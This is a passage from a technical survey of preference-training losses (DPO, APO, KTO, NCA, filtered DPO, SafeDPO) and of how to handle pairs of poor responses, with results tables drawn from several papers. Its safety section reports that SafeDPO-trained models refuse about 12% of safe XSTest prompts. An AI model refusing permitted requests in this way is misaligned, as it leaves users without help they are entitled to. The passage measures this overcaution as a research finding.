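*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to DPO (β = 0.1) for models with up to 405 billion parameters. The term was meant to keep responses correctly formatted and prevent the chosen ones from losing probability. Meta also excluded special formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down, and Meta had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly as a result.

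For DPO, Meta kept pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better" than the rejected one, and discarded pairs of similar responses. This filtered pairs by the quality gap, but Meta described no minimum quality for the chosen response, so a bad response could pass if the other one was much worse. Two other parts of the process made this less likely. Annotators could edit the preferred response to improve it, and for tool use they could edit one of the messages when both had major problems. Meta also repeated the process six times and mainly used the newest pairs, which came from its best models so far, so most chosen responses were probably close to the current model's standard.

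The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes combining an SFT term with a quality threshold. Nvidia saw both responses become less likely during DPO even when the chosen ones were good, and added the SFT term to reduce this. To avoid teaching the model low-quality responses, Nvidia used a reward model to select examples with high-quality chosen responses wherever there was no correct answer to check against. This left 160,000 examples. The threshold removed whole pairs, so it affected the DPO loss as well as the SFT term.

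The DPO stage barely changed the benchmark scores. IFEval rose from 61.4 to 61.7 and GSM8K from 87.9 to 88.5, while MT-Bench fell from 7.99 to 7.90. Nvidia then trained the model on 300,000 examples with a less strict filter, an SFT weight at the bottom of the range it had tried for DPO, and a different loss that accounts for the quality gap between responses. After the first round, IFEval was 78.2 and GSM8K was 91.1. Because the loss, the data and the SFT weight all changed together, these results do not show whether the strict filter helped or removed useful pairs.

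Developers could also apply the threshold to the SFT term alone. A pair whose chosen response scores 3 and rejected response scores 1 would stay in the DPO loss, where the comparison may still be informative, but the model would not receive extra training to imitate the response that scored 3. The right threshold would depend on the model. Since the ideal policy never raises the probability of a response that scores below the reference model's average, a practical minimum would be the average score of several responses the model writes to the same prompt.

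## Which training losses take account of how good the chosen response is?

Some losses can treat a poor chosen response differently from a good one, but only with information that a preference pair lacks. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) needs a judgement about the dataset as a whole, KTO needs a label for each response, and reward-conditioned training needs a score for each response. Other losses use scores only to compare responses to the same prompt, so they can still treat a pair of bad answers the same as a pair of good ones.

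### Choosing the direction in advance

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed APO in 2024 for cases like their earlier example, in which the chosen responses score 8 out of 10 and the model already writes responses worth 9. Developers pick one of two losses depending on which is better. With r_w and r_l as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

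APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which makes sense if the chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which makes sense if the chosen responses are worse than the model's own.

The gradients show how this works. Let δ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z is zero and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

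| Loss | Push on the chosen log-probability | Push on the rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | Up, by βδ(r_w) | Down, by βδ(r_l) |
| APO-down | Down, by β(δ(r_w) − δ(r_w − r_l)) | Down, by βδ(r_w − r_l) |

In APO-zero, the push on each response depends only on that response's implicit reward and fades as the reward moves away from zero. In APO-down, the two parts of the push on the chosen response cancel at the start of training, so the loss initially acts only on the rejected response. The push on the chosen response turns downward as the margin grows. For example, when the implicit reward is −0.5 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, the downward push is 0.04β on the chosen response and 0.20β on the rejected one. Once the chosen response has lost probability, APO-down lowers it further only while the rejected response's log-ratio has fallen more than twice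 as far. If the rejected response's log-ratio has fallen less than that, APO-down raises the chosen response instead.

The difference matters in the example with G, B and W, where the only pair is "B over W". These are the three policies that have the same DPO loss, with β = 1:

| G | B | W | Average reward | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.82 | −0.17 | −0.68 |
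| 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.61 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.46 | −0.15 |

The APO-down loss is lowest for the best policy, and the APO-zero loss is lowest for the worst. Fully minimizing APO-zero produces a policy that always writes B, while fully minimizing APO-down moves all the probability from B and W to G. But APO-down uses no information about G. It moves probability to whatever lies outside the pair, so it would promote an answer worse than W just as effectively.

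### The APO experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One dataset used the original UltraFeedback responses, and most of the chosen ones came from weaker models. In another, the rejected response was the model's own and the chosen response was a light revision of it by GPT-4-turbo, so the chosen response was usually better than the model's.

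They trained for 18 epochs and tested the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in score from the starting model across the 18 checkpoints. The June and August 2024 versions of the test contain different questions. Paired KTO is a variant of KTO that, like APO-zero, raises the chosen response.

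| Loss | Weaker chosen responses, June | Weaker chosen responses, August | Revised chosen responses, June | Revised chosen responses, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-down | +0.64 | +3.52 | −5.22 | −3.61 |
| DPO | −0.74 | +2.85 | −1.68 | +2.77 |
| SFT | −1.63 | +0.42 | −0.91 | +0.92 |
| APO-zero | −1.99 | +1.26 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| Paired KTO | −2.89 | +1.18 | +0.79 | +2.92 |

With weaker chosen responses, APO-down did best on both versions, and the losses that raise the chosen response's probability did worse than DPO. The order almost reversed with revised responses. The theory predicts this pattern, which is the most direct evidence that the right loss depends on how the chosen responses compare with the model's own.

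The evidence is much stronger for the revised responses, where APO-zero beat APO-down by about 8 points on both versions, far more than scores varied between checkpoints within a run. With weaker responses, APO-down led DPO by 1.4 points in June and 0.7 in August, while the standard deviation across each run's checkpoints was around 1 point. The June version has 988 questions, so APO-down's 0.64-point gain is about six questions. Each setting was also run only once, so the spread across checkpoints does not measure how much a second run would differ.

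It is also unclear whether training on the weaker pairs helps or harms the model. Four of the five losses lowered the June score, but all five raised the August score. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 2.4 points with APO-down and 2.9 with DPO, but fell by 2.4 with APO-zero, 5.7 with paired KTO and 22.3 with SFT. These results support avoiding losses that make weak responses more likely, but they do not support choosing APO-down over DPO.

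Plain DPO behaves partly like each of the two APO losses. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, the implicit rewards under DPO first rose, as they did under APO-zero, and then fell, as they did under APO-down. A developer who stops DPO early may therefore get a model closer to one trained with APO-zero, even when APO-down would suit the data better.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also trained on pairs of the model's own responses, with GPT-4-turbo choosing the better one. The chosen response in such a pair is usually only slightly better than the model's average response. The results were mixed. On the June version, APO-down had the better mean (+1.60 against +0.02), but APO-zero had the better single checkpoint (+4.65 against +3.65). The mean is more reliable, because picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores favours runs whose scores vary more.

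Training can also make a model worse when the chosen responses are good. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch instead of revising the model's own, the June mean fell for every loss that compares two responses, by 2.7 points for APO-zero and 12.5 for APO-down. Only SFT improved the model, by 0.5 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the two responses differed in too many ways unrelated to quality.

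### One loss for a mixed dataset

APO needs very little extra information, only a judgment of whether the chosen responses are generally better than the model's. A wrong judgment did more harm with the revised responses. Using APO-down on them instead of APO-zero lowered the score by 8 points, while using APO-zero on the weaker responses instead of APO-down lowered it by 2.3 to 2.6 points. This may be because the revisions were much better than the model's answers, while many of the weaker responses were only a little worse.

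Using one loss for the whole dataset is also wrong for some of the pairs. About a fifth of the UltraFeedback winners came from models at least as strong as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and APO-down lowers the probability of those responses along with the rest. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss for each pair with an off-the-shelf reward model, but they did not test this. One way would be to score several of the model's own answers to the prompt and use APO-zero only when the chosen response scores above their average. The reward model would then need to be accurate about levels of quality, not just about which of two responses is better. Developers would also have to repeat the comparison as training improves the model, because a response that was worth imitating at the start may later score below the average of the model's own answers.

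### Labelling each response separately

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that does without pairs. Each response has its own label, desirable or undesirable, so both responses to a prompt can be undesirable. If r is a response's log-ratio, its loss is

$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big)\ \text{if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big)\ \text{if undesirable}.$$

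Training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones, and the constants λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind counts. The reference point z_0 is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy as a whole and the reference model. Sampling new responses for this estimate would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt and average the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero.

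Suppose B and W are both labelled undesirable. With free logits, the first step in the original model raises the logit of G, the good answer, by 1.0 unit and lowers B's by 0.4 and W's by 0.6. G becomes more likely, whereas DPO on "B over W" made it less likely. G gains probability even though it is not in the data because it is the most common alternative.

The same labels have a different effect on the weaker model from the earlier example, which writes G 2% of the time, B 58% and W 40%. B's logit rises by 0.16 units, W's falls by 0.20 and G's rises by only 0.04. B becomes more likely even though it is labelled undesirable, because lowering W frees probability that goes mostly to B, the model's most common answer. Labelling both answers undesirable therefore works well only if the model already writes something better reasonably often.

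Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on data in which most responses were undesirable, but not on data in which all were. They discarded 90% of the desirable responses from a dataset, leaving ten undesirable ones for each desirable one, and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. In a GPT-4 evaluation, Llama-7B trained on the remaining data still did better than Llama-7B trained with DPO on all the pairs. KTO can evidently work with few desirable responses, though here each one counted more than thirteen times as much as an undesirable one. For most tasks, they recommend giving desirable responses at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. They suggest giving undesirable responses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

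KTO has no advantage with poor chosen responses if every chosen response is labelled desirable and every rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled responses this way in most of their experiments, and they call the assumption naive. KTO still worked well. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. But the model had scored 39.0% before this training, so many of the chosen responses may well have been better than its own.

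D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split preference pairs into single examples in the same way to train a stronger model with KTO. Training on the weaker UltraFeedback responses lowered the model's June MixEval-Hard score by 2.7 points, while training on the revised responses raised it by 1.5. Splitting the pairs did not prevent the drop, because KTO still treated the weak chosen responses as desirable.

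To use KTO on responses that have scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling those above a threshold as desirable. A fixed threshold suits faults such as dangerous advice, which is undesirable from any model. It suits general quality less well because, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out, the same response can be a good example for a weak model and a bad one for a strong model. With a threshold of 6 out of 10, KTO would push a model that usually writes responses scoring 9 towards responses scoring 7.

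KTO has some protection against wrong labels. The gradient for a response shrinks towards zero when its log-ratio is far above or below the reference point, so a response labelled desirable has little influence if the model has come to assign it a very low probability. DPO gives such cases more weight. But KTO may also make little use of correct examples that are hard to learn, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preferences are clean and consistent.

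### Learning what a low score looks like

Reward-conditioned training keeps poor responses and teaches the model that they are poor. Zhang and colleagues put a target score in the prompt, in words such as "generate responses of score 9", and define the reward as

$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where g is the target and r(x, y) is the judge's score. The best response is now the one closest to the target, not the one with the highest score.

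Each preference pair becomes two training examples. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the first example's prompt specifies a score of 3 and the original preference is kept. The second example's prompt specifies a score of 1 and the preference is reversed. DPO can then train the model on the doubled dataset with its ordinary loss. When people use the model, the prompt always specifies the highest score, usually 10.

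In the paper's earlier example, the responses are worth 9, 1 and 0, and a model trained with ordinary DPO can end up nearly always writing the one worth 1. When the prompt includes a target score, the optimal policy writes the response whose score matches the target. The response worth 1 is still preferred in a comparison, but only when the target is 1.

The doubling also removes any general push towards the chosen response. At the start of training, the two copies of a pair have equal weight and opposite preferences. Their gradients would cancel if the model ignored the target score in the prompt, so the model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to different target scores.

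Zhang and colleagues applied the method to UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SPPO is a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already been trained on UltraFeedback prompts. For the last column, they used only half of the pairs, so that doubling them gave the same number of examples as ordinary DPO.

| Model | Before | DPO | Reward-conditioned DPO | Reward-conditioned, half the pairs |
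|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.1 |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | |

The gains over DPO are large, and the half-data runs show that they don't come only from having more examples. The effect was much smaller on six academic benchmarks, where the average rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points over DPO for four models and fell by 0.3 for a fifth, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

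It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which responses are good. The trained Qwen model's win rate rose with the target score in its prompt, from 25.6 for a target of 6 to 28.7 for 8 and 31.2 for 10. But even with a target of 6, it scored higher than the ordinary DPO model, which reached 24.4 when given the same prompt with a target of 10. Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's scores with implicit rewards from a first round of DPO, and the win rate rose slightly, to 32.6. A poor chosen response can have a high implicit reward. If such rewards work as well as a judge's scores, most of the improvement may come from something other than accurate information about absolute quality.

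The method depends on accurate scores and on having some high-scoring responses. If the judge rates a fluent but false answer 9, the model is trained on it as an example of a 9, and asking for a 10 may then produce more fluent but false answers. If no response to a kind of prompt scores above 3, the model has to extrapolate what a 10 would be from the difference between a 1 and a 3. In the heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, a similar extrapolation from two headings to three ended at 81 headings.

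### Giving the chosen response a finite target

Noise-contrastive losses limit how far the chosen response should rise. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose a loss called NCA. It treats training as a guessing game in which a response came either from the reference model or from the ideal policy, and the policy's implicit reward determines the guess. For a pair, the loss is

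$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The first term raises the chosen response's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when σ(r_w) is 2/3, meaning an implicit reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the response's probability has then doubled. In the example, NCA on "B over W" would take B from 0.30 to 0.60, remove W and leave G with 0.40. An SFT term would keep pushing B towards 1. At the more usual β of 0.1, however, a response can become 1,024 times as likely before the terms balance, so the limit does little to restrain a kind of answer that the model already writes often.

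The pair version needs no scores and is no better than DPO at recognizing a bad winner. Chen and colleagues also give a version for several scored responses to a prompt. With K responses and a constant α, response i gets an upward weight of

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

and a downward weight of 1/K. At the start of training it rises if the upward weight is larger. Suppose four responses score 9, 9, 3 and 1. A pair made from the last two would lead DPO to raise the response that scored 3, but here its upward weight is close to zero and NCA lowers it.

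The ideal solution for this version keeps the threshold β log Z, which cancels in DPO, so in theory training raises the probability of only those responses whose reward is above the threshold. But the loss estimates Z from the K responses in the dataset, and the estimate is right for the model only if those responses resemble the ones the model writes. If the only responses are B and W, the estimated threshold (with α = 1) is about −0.57 instead of 1.39, and the probability of B rises.

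The weights also depend only on differences between scores. Four responses that score 1, 1, 1 and 2 get the same weights as four that score 8, 8, 8 and 9, and in both cases NCA raises the probability of the best one. If the judge overrates all the responses to a prompt by the same amount, the weights don't change, but if it overrates only one, that response gets too much weight.

NCA did best where the chosen responses were likely to be right. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, a Mistral 7B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with the pair version of NCA and to 25.5 with DPO. The larger Mixtral 8×7B model's average rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA and fell to 50.1 with DPO. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for maths and coding, where good answers are rare and staying close to them matters. They think DPO may suit general instructions better, because the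 preferred response there is often not ideal. Their advice fits the evidence on SFT terms, which also help most when the chosen response is correct.

### Matching the size of the quality gap

DPO keeps trying to widen the margin of every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better. Fisch and colleagues replace this with a target. A separate reward model gives the two responses scores s₁ and s₂. If m is the margin, here the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, the loss is

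$$\big((s_1 - s_2) - m\big)^2.$$

If the scores are 3 and 1, training raises the margin to 2 and reduces it if it goes higher. This prevents the margin from growing without limit, as it can when each pair has only one preference judgment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the loss that Nvidia used in the later stage of Nemotron-4's preference training has a similar aim.

But scores of 9 and 7 give the same target as scores of 3 and 1, because the loss uses only the gap between the scores, although the reward model also supplies their level. In the example, all three policies in the APO table have a margin of 2 and would have a loss of zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the ideal policy if the data cover every possible pair of responses, but as with DPO, this guarantee does not help when the good answer is missing from the data.

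One of their additions, a penalty based on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), does limit the damage. The penalty grows as the policy becomes less likely to write what the reference model writes. Many policies have a margin of 2, and a small penalty of this kind selects one of them. In the example, that policy leaves G at 0.50 and sets B to about 0.46 and W to 0.04. G's probability no longer falls, although it still doesn't rise as it should. The penalty is equivalent to an SFT term that imitates the reference model's own responses instead of the chosen ones.

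The loss ignores the original preference label, so if the reward model scores the worse response higher, the policy learns to prefer it. Fisch and colleagues tested this risk with summaries of Reddit posts. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, then evaluated the resulting policies with a separate reward model that tended to favour longer summaries. Where shorter summaries won at least half the time, matching the reward gap beat DPO, even though the reward model it used had learned from the same skewed data.

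The best method in those cases used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. For each batch, the policy matched whichever model was closest to its current implicit rewards, with the KL penalty added. On ordinary helpfulness data, this version beat DPO only narrowly, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9%. Using several reward models can therefore reduce the harm from a bias, but only if the designers know which bias to vary.

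### Later comparisons

Two later studies compared some of these losses directly. One of them, *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025), trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model's AlpacaEval win rate was 32.9% before training, 34.4% after DPO and 34.0% after APO-zero. It reached 36.0% with a variant of APO-zero that stops adjusting a response's probability once it has changed enough. The standard deviations were about 1.7 points, so the results do not show which loss is better.

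*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared DPO, APO-zero and NCA on text-to-speech models, which also predict tokens and so can be trained with the same losses. The rejected responses were the model's own, and the chosen ones were either human recordings or speech from a stronger model. For CosyVoice, one of the two models trained, converting the human recordings into its own tokens removed most of their advantage in clarity, so those chosen responses were not clearly better than what the model already produced.

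The table shows the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong after training on the human recordings, with two values of β. Before this training, the error rate for CosyVoice was 3.87%.

| Loss | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Change in chosen log-probability per token, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | −0.348 |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% | +0.083 |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% | +0.033 |

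APO-zero and NCA were much less sensitive to β than DPO and did not make the model worse. When the chosen speech came from the stronger model and kept its advantage, all three losses improved CosyVoice. DPO did slightly better than the other two, with an error rate of 3.27%, even though it made the chosen responses less likely.

Raising the likelihood of the chosen response without checking whether that helps can make a model worse, as happened with the other model, GPT-SoVITS. Training on human recordings with APO-zero made the chosen responses more likely, by 0.138 per token, but the error rate on the same test rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. It rose to 18.12% with DPO and to only 9.71% with NCA. Vu and colleagues did not include APO-down, the one loss in this group designed to lower the likelihood of a chosen response that is worse than what the model can already produce.

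## Should pairs of two poor responses be dropped, repaired or kept?

Repairing a pair is usually the best choice when someone can write or check a better response, because the new pair then contains a good answer. Dropping the pair takes less work and suits a model that already writes better answers than those in the pair, but it can remove the hardest prompts from the dataset. Keeping the pair makes sense when one response is clearly better than the other and at least as good as what the model usually writes. To choose between these options, a team has to know which pairs are poor, and it can't tell that from preference labels alone.

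### Filtered DPO

Morimura and colleagues designed filtered DPO (fDPO) to drop pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the model now writes. It needs a reward model, which they trained on the same preference data. Each epoch has four steps:

1. The current model writes one new response to every prompt.
2. The reward model scores the new response and the chosen response.
3. If the new response scores higher, fDPO discards the pair for the rest of training.
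4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The standard rises as the model improves, so a chosen response that was worth learning from in the first epoch may fall below it in the fifth. The decision does not depend on the rejected response.

Morimura and colleagues tested fDPO on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, they built a weak dataset, where the chosen response was the better of two samples from the model, and a strong one, where it was the best of 16. They then mixed the two in equal parts. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fDPO on the mixed data did as well as DPO on the strong data alone.

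A second test used Anthropic's human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Morimura and colleagues kept the original responses for a quarter of the data, treating them as high quality, and had the 2.8-billion-parameter model write the responses for the rest. A separate "gold" reward model labelled the new pairs and scored the trained models, with the starting model's average set to zero.

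| Data | Training | Gold reward | Wins against the starting model, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpfulness | fDPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmlessness | fDPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

The gains are well above the variation between the three runs of each method, and GPT-4o did not label any of the data. But the models are tiny by current standards, and many of the weak pairs came from the model itself.

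### What a faulty reward model would do

fDPO uses its reward model only to decide which pairs to keep, so a faulty one cannot reverse a preference, but it can make fDPO discard good pairs and keep bad ones. Suppose the reward model scores fluent but false answers above correct ones. If the chosen response is correct and the model being trained writes a false one, fDPO discards a pair that would have corrected the model. If the chosen response is false and the model writes a correct one, fDPO keeps the bad pair. With a reward model that favours long answers, fDPO would similarly discard pairs with short, good chosen responses, and would discard more of them as the model's own answers grew longer.

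The filter also removes good pairs by chance, even with a perfect reward model, because each check uses a single new sample. A chosen response that beats 90% of what the model writes has a 10% chance of losing each check, so it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Comparing its reward with the average reward of several samples would be fairer. Still, Morimura and colleagues found that a more lenient filter, which discarded a pair only if the new response won by a set margin, generally gave worse results. In their experiments, keeping bad pairs seems to have done more harm than losing good ones.

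Other attempts at filtering went badly. In their study of instruction quality, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of improving 32,000 UltraFeedback examples before training Llama 3 8B with DPO:

| Data | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts and responses | 4.91 | 11.9 |
| Filtered by reward | 4.76 | 9.0 |
| Responses revised after feedback | 4.82 | 11.8 |
| Weak prompts rewritten by GPT-4o | 5.38 | 18.8 |

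The filtered dataset was smaller than the original, which may explain part of the drop. Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta at first kept only those coding examples that earlier Llama 3 models rated as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, and this gave the best results. These examples were for SFT, but the same problem can arise with preference pairs. Two bad answers are most likely on hard prompts, so dropping such pairs removes the problems on which the model most needs help.

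### Repairing the response

A person or a stronger model can repair a pair by rewriting one of the responses until it is good. The rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the poor original can serve as the rejected one. In the example with G, B and W, this adds the missing comparison "G over B", which made B's probability fall instead of rise.

Llama 3's annotators made repairs of this kind, which left some prompts with three ranked responses: the edited one, the original choice and the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta meant these edits to widen the quality gap. They propose making the smallest change that improves the response, a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

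For the revised pairs in the APO experiment, GPT-4-turbo revised the model's own responses to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging, while leaving most of the text unchanged. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. The revision corrected the number to three and kept the outline of the answer.

The table compares these pairs with those for which GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts from scratch. It shows the average change in MixEval-Hard score on both versions of the test.

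| Loss | Revisions, June | New answers, June | Revisions, August | New answers, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7 | −6.9 | +2.8 | −4.4 |
| APO-zero | +2.9 | −2.7 | +4.4 | −12.0 |
| SFT | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +2.7 |

Revisions did far better than new answers with both losses that compare responses. SFT showed the opposite pattern, so the new answers probably did worse with those losses because they differed from the rejected ones in many irrelevant ways, not because their quality was low. Repair does not guarantee improvement, since DPO on the revised pairs still lowered the June score.

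Small revisions suit wrong or incomplete answers better than dangerous ones. If both responses explain how to read a partner's private messages, correcting a sentence or two will not help, because a good answer would be a refusal or different advice. For safety data, developers can generate a suitable response instead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia collected responses from five open models, using only safe ones as chosen responses and unsafe ones or needless refusals as rejected responses. Nvidia trained a reward model on these pairs, but developers could also use them for DPO.

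If the prompt is the problem, rewriting it may be better than rewriting the response. Lee and colleagues had the model answer each prompt twice. When the lower-scoring answer fell below a threshold, GPT-4o diagnosed and rewrote the prompt, up to three times, and the model answered again. This produced the large gain in the last row of their table, and each revision cost about a quarter of a cent. However, the same reward model had selected the weak prompts and labelled the final pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 gain from rewriting shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. Training on rewritten prompts also gives the model less practice with the vague prompts people actually write.

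### What a "both bad" mark adds

Marking pairs as "both bad" lets the team drop them, repair them or train on them with a different loss. The mark is most useful when annotators also record which response they prefer. If they can choose only "A", "B" or "neither", an answer of "neither" doesn't record which response was less bad.

Absolute ratings also show the size of the quality gap, and they let the team change the minimum later without having the responses judged again. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such ratings to select safety pairs for training the LLM-jp-4 models. An AI judge scored several responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for safety, and the developers paired the best response with the worst only if the best scored above 3 and the gap was at least 1. This rule kept a pair scored 4 and 3 but excluded one scored 3 and 1, despite its larger gap. *Patching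 LLM Like Software* (2025) combines a minimum gap with an "Acceptable Winner Filter" so that the model does not learn from pairs in which both responses are harmful.

Ratings are reliable only if the judge can assess how good a response is in absolute terms. In the small human check by Lee and colleagues, the reward model's decision about whether a prompt needed rewriting matched the human majority in 76.7% of cases, so a threshold based on that model would have misjudged nearly a quarter of them.

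A safety dataset can look much better than it is if it doesn't record how good each response is on its own. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's data, 87.2% of the rejected responses were judged safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. All their training runs used this cleaned data, so the results do not show how much the cleaning helped.

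### Pairs of two unsafe responses

PKU-SafeRLHF records whether each response is safe, and some training methods use these labels. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from preferences about helpfulness and rearranges the pairs before training. The table compares its rule with a simpler one that only drops pairs.

| More helpful response | Other response | SafeDPO | Dropping only |
|---|---|---|---|
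| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap | Drop |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop | Drop |

SafeDPO then trains with the DPO loss, plus an optional extra margin for pairs of one safe and one unsafe response.

The case for dropping the last kind of pair is that an ideal safe policy would never write either response, so their order is irrelevant. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, reach the same rule by subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. If both responses are unsafe, the difference between their rewards is

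$$(r_w - C) - (r_l - C) = r_w - r_l.$$

When both responses in a pair are unsafe and receive the same safety penalty, the penalty cancels out of the preference loss, however large it is. The loss would then treat the pair as DPO does and push the model towards the more helpful of the two unsafe answers. Dropping the pair prevents this.

The argument is about the end of training, though. At the start, the model may often write both kinds of unsafe answer, and dropping the pair also discards the information that both are unacceptable. An unpaired loss such as KTO could use that information to make both less likely.

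Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and tested it on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, dropping pairs with an unsafe winner | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on safety preferences | 81.5% | 4.0% |
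| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Dropping pairs with an unsafe winner helped only a little. Both that rule and SafeDPO remove pairs of two unsafe responses, so the large difference between them must come from SafeDPO's swapped pairs and extra margin. On another test, SafeDPO was highly effective even without the margin, which suggests that the swapped pairs matter more. These pairs, which the simpler rule drops, train the model to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one that was originally preferred.

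DPO on safety preferences also worked fairly well, although it does not remove pairs where the winner is only the less harmful of two unsafe answers. Such pairs may do limited harm when the data also contain many comparisons with safe answers. This comparison does not isolate their effect, because SafeDPO differs from the baseline in several other ways. SafeDPO got a perfect score, but it also refused about one safe request in eight.

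Removing unsafe pairs does not prevent likelihood displacement either. When Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Gemma-2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen responses became markedly less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO.

### When to keep the pair

The main reason to keep a pair of poor responses is a clear quality gap between them. Geng and colleagues found that DPO could improve a model using chosen responses from a weaker model. Yao and colleagues found that judges ranked wrong answers much more reliably when the score difference was large. When the gap is small, the model can learn little from the pair and the risk of a wrong label is high.

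The gap should also account for much of the difference between the two responses. Huang and Goyal measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

The rewards come from a reward model, e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same reward gap, the pair with more similar responses gets the higher DCRM score. Across the datasets tested, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. High similarity can also increase displacement if it extends to the hidden states, though a small edit distance alone does not predict displacement.

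Huang and Goyal also show why it is risky to choose the preferred response by which model wrote it. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct and used them to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had scored 14.2 on AlpacaEval 2. When a reward model picked the winner of each pair, the score rose to 20.0. When they used the same pairs but always preferred the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, the score fell to 10.3. Geng and colleagues had good results when they always preferred one model's answers, but their two models came from the same family. The Gemma and Mistral answers differed in style, for example in their use of emojis, and the trained model learned these differences.

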